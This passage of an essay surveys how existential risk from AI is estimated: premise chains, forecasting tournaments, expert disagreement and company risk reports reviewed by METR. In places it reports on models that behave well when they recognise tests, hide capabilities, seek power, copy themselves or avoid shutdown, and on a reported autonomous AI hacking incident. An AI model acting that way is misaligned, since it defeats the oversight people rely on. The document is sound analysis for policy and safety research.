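Each invented number is within 25 percentage points of Carlsmith's, and a sensible person could hold any of them, yet the highest total is more than 50 times the lowest. When Carlsmith put in his own low and high values, he got about 1% and 40%. He also admitted his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

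His reasons are more useful than his total because critics can examine them one at a time. He gives the alignment premise 40% because developers select systems for good performance without directly controlling their objectives, though he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. His 65% for serious damage allows for the possibility that smaller incidents might alarm people into acting first. He goes no higher than 40% for the loss of human power because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the end of human control. He gives less support for other numbers. The 65% for the arrival of such systems comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report, and he says he has not thought very much about the 95%. Each of the six probabilities is still his personal judgement.

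A reader can also bring the chain up to date. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled would set both to 100%, and the other four numbers would then give about 10%:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

The other four may also need to change. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the premises to narrower claims that researchers can investigate, such as whether some AI systems will know if they are in training or in real use. Findings on such questions could greatly change the probability given to one premise, whereas it is much harder to say what finding would change a 5% estimate given without any premises.

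### Where the multiplication misleads

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 1.6%. Silver later acknowledged that the estimate was far too low. According to titotal, the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones would probably do well in the later ones too. Carlsmith sees the same danger in his own argument. To estimate the probability of his fifth premise, a person has to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, although everyone had good reasons to prevent it. People who don't fully imagine that world will be too confident that it recovers.

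The number of steps also affects the estimate. People seldom give a premise a probability as high as 99%, so adding premises tends to lower the total, whatever the subject. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), and again as an argument that people will avoid disaster. Both versions implied a risk of about 5%, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, and he does not think the rewriting removes much of the bias.

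A chain also leaves out any route to disaster that skips a step:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises hold) + P(catastrophe by another route)

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the definition seeking power anyway. He leaves out people who use AI to seize power and AI failures unrelated to power-seeking, so his 5% is not comparable to a survey answer about existential risk from AI of every kind. Because of these omissions, he calls his estimates lower bounds, but they are lower bounds only for someone who accepts the six numbers.

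Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that the usual method of multiplying the average probability of each step makes the risk look too high when people are very unsure about those probabilities. Suppose disaster takes two independent steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a risk of 25%. But there are four equally likely cases, with risks of about 98%, 1%, 1% and 0.01%, so in three of the four the risk is 1% or less.

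Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that follow AI risk. He used steps close to Carlsmith's, but set no deadline and assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe. When Bates modelled the spread of the answers at each step, his best estimate fell to about 1.6%, and he concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

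The argument is right about the typical world, but it does not show that 18.7% is too high a number to act on. In the two-step example, the average of the four risks is still 25%, so a person who cannot tell which world they live in faces a 25% chance of disaster. When the steps are independent, multiplying their average probabilities always gives the average risk. Because the risk varies so much between worlds, it would be very useful to find out which one we live in, and Bates recommends spending much more on questions such as whether alignment will turn out to be easy. He also accepts that his result depends on AI risk being a series of steps that must all happen. He does not regard 1.6% as negligible either, and says he would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow to a stranger if it carried that chance of death.

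### Asking a good forecaster

Many people skip the steps and forecast the total directly. This requires only a willing forecaster and produces a number for any question, even one nobody knows anything about.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about existential risks. Few people changed their minds. By the end, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons for these estimates, hoping to find models, but found speculation. For example, one idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

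Ignorance can push a risk estimate up. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about supervolcanoes wants to be humble, so he puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is about 700 times lower. The format of the question can change an estimate even more. When college graduates estimated the chance of extinction caused by AI, those who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 30 million, while those asked for a percentage gave a median of 2%.

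Forecasters normally earn trust through calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For small probabilities, checking it takes a great many cases. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance each time it could occur, and it never occurs. To reject the 1% at the usual 5% significance level, a critic needs a run of cases so long that it would have less than a 5% chance of being free of the event if the forecaster were right:

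0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298

It takes about 300 independent cases without an event to reject a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to reject a rate of one in a thousand. There are no such cases for extinction by superintelligent AI, because nobody has built a superintelligence. The decades that have passed safely don't test what would happen if somebody did, and if extinction occurred, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

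Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are reliable. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. The other is clearly better, but under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

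That goes too far. The figure of a hundred million questions is based on the two forecasters answering different questions, so that luck outweighs a tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or roughly a thousand if every question were also about an event with a true chance below 1%. Someone could run such a test, and it would show who exaggerates the chance of rare events in general, which is worth knowing, but not who understands AI.

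Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers can use them if the question means what it appears to mean. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Even a perfect record on such milestones would be much better evidence for a forecaster's view of when powerful AI will arrive than for their view of whether people can control it.

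### Should policy use these probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on any existing estimate of existential risk from AI. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, or to companies and academics doing so. Their argument starts from a principle of political legitimacy, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. An official who limits the open release of AI models, for instance, must therefore be able to explain the estimate behind the decision to the people it disadvantages.

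They then argue that only past frequencies, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's record could justify such an estimate to a sceptic. Extinction by AI has no close precedent. There is no theory for it like the physics of asteroids, because the unknowns concern technical progress and governance. And nobody has a record of forecasting anything similar.

They also argue that the errors probably make the estimates too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the upper end of their range.

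The last premise is that cost-benefit analysis leads from a poorly supported estimate to a drastic policy. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development. If the analysis also counts everyone who might ever live, almost any probability can justify almost any measure, much as Pascal argued that the smallest chance of heaven was reason enough to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

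Most of the factual premises are sound. Carlsmith calls his numbers "unstable" and wants readers to hold them very lightly. But if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify one of 0.01% either. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is a confident judgement about something they call unknowable. The commenter also asked why a policy must be worth having if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

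The essay's defence, given in a footnote, is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom, so high estimates deserve more scrutiny than low ones. This is a respectable political principle, but it leaves open how likely the disaster is. People who think AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives would also place the burden differently, since they never agreed to the gamble.

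Another reply is that an official who refuses to name a probability will act on one anyway. In Carlsmith's words, people's actions "often express 'bets'" about the future even without a forecast. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would remove a quarter of the risk of a loss that the official values at $100 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of the loss, p, is high enough:

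p > $10 billion ÷ (0.25 × $100 trillion) = 0.04%

This threshold is the break-even probability, above which a measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost. An official who rejects the measure as poor value for money is acting as if the risk were below 0.04%, and should be able to explain why.

This reply is weaker than its supporters tend to think. An official might reject the measure because it violates someone's rights, or might not decide by expected value, and in either case the refusal doesn't imply any particular probability. Officials can also choose a policy without a reliable number, and a probability doesn't become accurate because a decision depends on it. Still, the calculation replaces a hopeless question, the exact size of the risk, with the easier question of whether the risk is above or below a certain level, which people may agree on even if their estimates differ a hundredfold.

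Another commenter on the essay pointed out that a forecast of disaster usually allows for what people will do to prevent it, which is a problem for worriers and sceptics alike. A low figure might mean that the danger is small, or that the forecaster expects governments to deal with it. If officials took the second kind of figure as a reason to do nothing, they would make it wrong. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such clean baseline, because companies will work on making their systems controllable in any case, if only to sell them. The commenter thought this made the probabilities useless. A less drastic response is to ask each forecaster for two numbers, one with the proposed policy and one without it.

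### Testing the systems that exist

None of the estimates described so far requires examining an actual AI system. AI companies have also begun to judge near-term risk by testing their current models and reasoning from the results. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

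That rating comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which supports it with eight claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm from milder misalignment. The eight claims form another chain, but their likelihoods are given in words instead of numbers.

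Anthropic bases its claim about unnoticed misalignment on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It rates each as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would weaken the evidence from behavioural tests and probably from earlier models too. The company lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that models are hiding abilities or that their behaviour could change suddenly as they grow.

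METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, published its opinion of this argument on 20 October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders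 would suppose.

Both assessments rate the risk as low, but for an official their reasons matter more than the shared verdict. If models are safe because they reliably pursue what people intend, a more capable model trained the same way may well be safe too. But if they are safe because they can't yet do catastrophic harm, every improvement reduces the safety margin. On Jurkovic and colleagues' reasoning, the risk might therefore not stay low after the next release.

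It is also getting harder to tell how capable the models are. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that Anthropic's August report covers, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research.

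In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Greater access had not settled the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

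Tests of what a model would choose to do are less developed than tests of what it can do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI would try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or merely taught them to do well on the benchmarks. She adds that it is hard to limit the risk estimate with confidence even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce far more powerful systems.

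Even excellent tests of today's models would not solve that last problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but said he remained "very worried" about future ones. These views are consistent, because getting from a model's test results to a probability for 2070 or 2100 requires a forecast of what developers will build next and how it will behave, based on either a chain of steps or someone's judgement. A company that rates the risk from its July models "low" and a researcher who puts the risk for the century at 20% may therefore agree about every test result.

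## Finding out why experts still disagree

People who agree about every test result can still give estimates of existential risk that differ a hundredfold. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought people who disagree together to discuss the risk, first in its 2022 tournament and then in an eight-week debate between 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Almost no one adopted the other side's view, but the second study rules out some of the simpler explanations for the disagreement.

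### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a contest in several stages that gave 169 forecasters incentives to forecast well, explain their reasoning clearly, persuade others and change their own minds. Participants competed in teams for money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, specialists and superforecasters were supposed to converge on good answers by combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction.

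The groups continued to disagree. The table gives their median estimates for 2100, taken from Karger and colleagues' results and the Institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
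| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The AI specialists rated the probability of extinction by AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Specialists also gave higher figures for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, though the difference was smaller. Some of the gap may therefore come from the sort of person who chooses to study disasters in general.

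The two groups often disagreed less on short-range questions. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall on short-range questions.

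Critics thought the tournament had not given the arguments a fair hearing. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never heard the case for AI extinction before and could not absorb it in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other topics. Other critics said that the teams talked less as the months went by, and that few of the specialists knew much about machine learning. The prizes also could not reward accurate forecasts about 2100, because the outcomes won't be known for decades.

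### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these complaints in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023, they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected their estimates to be above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the wider effective altruism community suggested them. All 22 earned an hourly rate for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

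The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and most attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Most of the remaining debate took place on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when it became combative.

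The study defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of AI.

| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
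|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians were 250 times apart at the start and about 170 times apart at the end. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and another gave no reason. The sixth had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, which the study's definition left out, so that person had not necessarily become more hopeful.

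Misunderstanding does not explain the result well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each side finished by listing the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had said for itself. But the sceptics left out one important argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, which the concerned group had listed first.

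The lack of movement is also not very surprising. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the AI participants could only exchange arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that discussion gave the participants little new evidence about what AI will do. The organisers had also picked sceptics whose estimates of the risk were still below 1% after extensive argument in a tournament. The study is therefore much more informative about committed opponents than about researchers who are still undecided.

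### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers worked out the remaining number, the risk if the event did not happen, from the rule that the two cases must average out to the person's present estimate:

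P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe, if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe, if no event)

The rule limits how likely a sceptic can think it is that their estimate will rise sharply. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The table gives each camp's median answers to six of the questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the rows need not satisfy the formula.

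| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
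| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The evaluator's finding was one of the best cruxes for bringing the camps together. It would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, though the median sceptic gave it only a 1% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Learning about economic growth, which people argue about constantly, would not change the estimate of the median member of either camp.

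Each camp would change its view most if people it already trusted changed theirs. News that alignment researchers had become much less worried would cut the concerned group's median estimate to 6% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple imitation, since people whose reasoning you respect have probably seen something important if they change their minds. But the camps therefore disagree about whose judgement counts as evidence, which no fact about AI can settle.

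People may also be bad at predicting how they would react. One question described two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the risk would then be 37%. When the organisers asked again and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, with one answer of 6% and another of 90%. Concerned participants had also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three lowered their estimates during the study because of policy.

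### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Those 22 people knew the arguments well by the end. Most AI researchers have had much less contact with them, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. A third of the respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The figure was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

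Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many respondents fit neither label neatly. For instance, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

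The respondents who knew least about safety research were also the least worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, and squaring it gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with the other:

(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

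Even that correlation may not be an effect of knowledge. About 9% of the respondents, or roughly ten people, were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field found through an AI safety fellowship. They were much more worried than everyone else and much more familiar with the terms, so they could account for a large part of the correlation. A sceptic could also argue that people worry more when they know less, because the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

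Field ran a small randomized experiment, which can separate cause from selection. Each respondent read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. The warnings had no clear effect on opinions. However, the 87 people left by that stage were too few to detect a modest effect, and they read for only about five minutes, so the result does not show what a term of study would do.

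The collaboration is stronger evidence against Field's suggestion. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain instrumental convergence, and still put the risk near 0.1%. In the AI Impacts survey, the people who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate only four percentage points higher than those who had thought little. Even if learning caused all of that difference, it would be much smaller than the gap between the camps. Unfamiliarity may well explain why some researchers have never worried about AI, but not why other sceptics studied the arguments and rejected them.

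People also choose whether to work on the subject. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the team had looked for people who had published on subjects such as self-improving AI, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. Of the 182 people invited, 157 did not take part. The 20 out of 25 figure therefore describes people close to the topic and can't be generalized to all AI researchers.

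The disagreement within this group is more informative, because everyone in it had thought about the question. Most described the same path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that does research by itself. They disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical than company researchers that progress would become explosive. The company researchers may know more, since they see models before release, or they may have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress. Outsiders could soon find it even harder to tell which explanation is right. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

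### Explanations that fit the evidence

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast and sorts their premises into four kinds: definitional, factual, causal and moral. This division is useful to officials because only some of these premises would change with better data.

Some of the disagreement is about concepts. Both camps in the collaboration expected AI to exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But they gave very different dates when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The sceptics were imagining something more like a tool,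 which would still need people for a long tail of tasks, would lack good robot bodies and would take decades to spread through the economy. They also saw a 20% chance that people would build such AI but choose not to use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

How far the two groups disagree also depends on the period and outcome they are asked about. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad results from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in average well-being. The concerned group gave such an outcome a 40% chance over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave it 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this finding its headline. The agreement is real, but it depends on both the longer period and the wider list of outcomes. For the same list by 2100, the concerned group's figure was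 35% and the sceptics' was 7.6%. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the figures were 12% and 0.02%.

Starting assumptions about how the world works probably account for more of the gap. One concerned participant described the difference in terms of what each camp thinks will happen by default. Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must all go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has four items, and each item has a 70% chance:

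If disaster needs all four: 0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

If survival needs all four: 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

People who are equally confident about each item reach opposite conclusions when they disagree about which outcome needs explaining. This is why it mattered that the sceptics' summary left out the argument about survival. The sceptics began by observing that societies usually change slowly and react to danger. The concerned group began with what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would live safely beside something smarter than themselves.

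A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann shows why such assumptions matter. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational people who start from identical probabilities must end up with the same estimate if they all know one another's current estimates and know one another to be rational. The theorem does not describe real people very well, but it narrows the possible reasons for a disagreement. If two sensible groups know each other's estimates and still differ by a factor of 170, they probably started from different probabilities, or at least one of them does not trust the other's reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of both.

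Starting assumptions have this much influence only because there is so little theory or data to override them. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of consensus a sign of an immature technical field. They say nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, whereas the three winners of the Turing Award for neural networks are split two to one over the danger from AI. In most fields immaturity is reassuring, but they argue that AI is an exception because companies build ever more capable systems without understanding how they work. Physicists who still argued about the nature of matter, by contrast, were nowhere near building a bomb.

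They concede that disagreement doesn't prove their thesis. A field too immature to show that its systems are safe may also be too immature to show that they will kill everyone. One sceptic in the collaboration thought that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has something like mathematics behind it. A reader of the Institute's summary thought that an argument that can't persuade clever people with good forecasting records is too weak to overcome the poor record of long, complicated arguments about the future. Another reader defended the concerned camp by arguing that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, since the past contains no examples. That is a fair explanation of why the camp's arguments are theoretical, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

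"Immature field" and "speculative hypothesis" describe the same shortage of evidence. It is possible to agree both with Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the shortage is a reason to stop building advanced AI, and with the sceptics, who think it is a reason to doubt the prediction.

New evidence does not automatically help, because each side can fit it into what it already believes. The clearest example is the question of whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a median chance of 43% and the sceptics 2%, but participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Of the 22 participants, ten said it would make them more worried, eight said less, and four said neither. Some saw explosive growth as proof of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought that if people could use AI so profitably, they must be able to control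 it. Even the evaluator's finding would reassure some concerned participants, who thought it far better to detect the ability in a test than to discover it later.

Values explain more of the disagreement about what to do than of the gap between the experts' probabilities. Many of the sceptics found their own numbers alarming. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. Values also affect how much evidence a person demands before taking a danger seriously, so two people could agree that the evidence is thin and still disagree about whether it is enough. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings about AI as "fearmongering narratives". The paper takes no side on the danger itself, but argues that a possible disaster of this size should need little evidence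 to get serious attention.

### What would make a consensus trustworthy?

The philosopher Boaz Miller gives three conditions for treating agreement among researchers as a sign of knowledge, since people can also agree because they share a bias or an interest. The agreement should appear to rest on several independent lines of evidence, the researchers should share standards for what counts as evidence, and they should come from socially diverse backgrounds, so that a common prejudice is an unlikely explanation. Experts on AI risk do not agree, but Miller's conditions can still help policymakers see what is missing and judge how far to trust any future agreement.

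Independent evidence is scarce. The case for existential risk relies heavily on a few theoretical ideas, especially instrumental convergence, and many of its supporters learned them from the same writers. Tests of current models are a second, fast-growing line of evidence, but we can learn little from them about systems that nobody has built. The case for very low risk relies on the slow pace of past change, which is a single line of evidence no matter how many examples illustrate it.

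Shared standards of evidence will take longer to reach. The concerned group was willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Until they share a standard, a result that convinces one group may seem irrelevant to the other, as the crux about alignment researchers did.

Social diversity among the concerned experts is also weak. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after a "shallow investigation" that consisted of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm. Karnofsky concluded then that no academic field could claim the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, or staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.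 The same foundation later paid for Carlsmith's report and for the adversarial collaboration, and helped choose the concerned half of its participants. Agreement among these experts therefore counts for less than the same agreement among researchers who had never met, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. An official should be just as careful with a future consensus among AI company employees that their products are safe.

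### Has 2026 narrowed the gap?

The answer to at least one of the collaboration's questions is probably already yes. The question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. In 2023 the median sceptic had thought a yes twice as likely as the median concerned participant had. But neither camp expected it to matter much, and their answers implied that the gap between them would remain about as wide as before. AI can become much better at mathematics without anyone learning what goals it will have or how people will respond.

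The break-in at Hugging Face in July bears more directly on the dispute, because the sceptics had asked for demonstrations of harmful behaviour. Autonomous hacking was one of the kinds of power-seeking on the organisers' list. The crux also required developers to try to disable or destroy the system responsible, and even then the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk only to 0.2%. Public reactions have matched people's earlier positions. LeCun treats the attack as bad engineering, and Amodei sees it as a small version of the catastrophe he fears. Sceptics would find it harder to reconcile their view with an independent finding that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory.

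There is some sign that superforecasters and experts are converging on smaller disasters. In the Institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts did to an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. That question is much milder than the ones about extinction, and the panel answered it before the break-in. The simplest way to learn how the larger gap has changed this year would be to ask the same 22 people the 2023 questions again.

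The change that would have most reassured the concerned group has not happened. Christiano and Soares are two of the five alignment researchers whose opinions that question tracks, and neither seemed in 2026 to have halved their estimate. If they keep their views until 2030, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah would all have to halve theirs for that change to happen.

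## Deciding which experts to trust

An official's estimate of the risk depends almost entirely on which kind of expert they trust. In the 2023 debate over AI extinction, the Forecasting Research Institute classed all the concerned participants as experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. An official who most values knowledge of the subject will therefore lean towards the concerned group's estimate of 20%, and one who most values a forecasting record will lean towards the sceptics' 0.12%.

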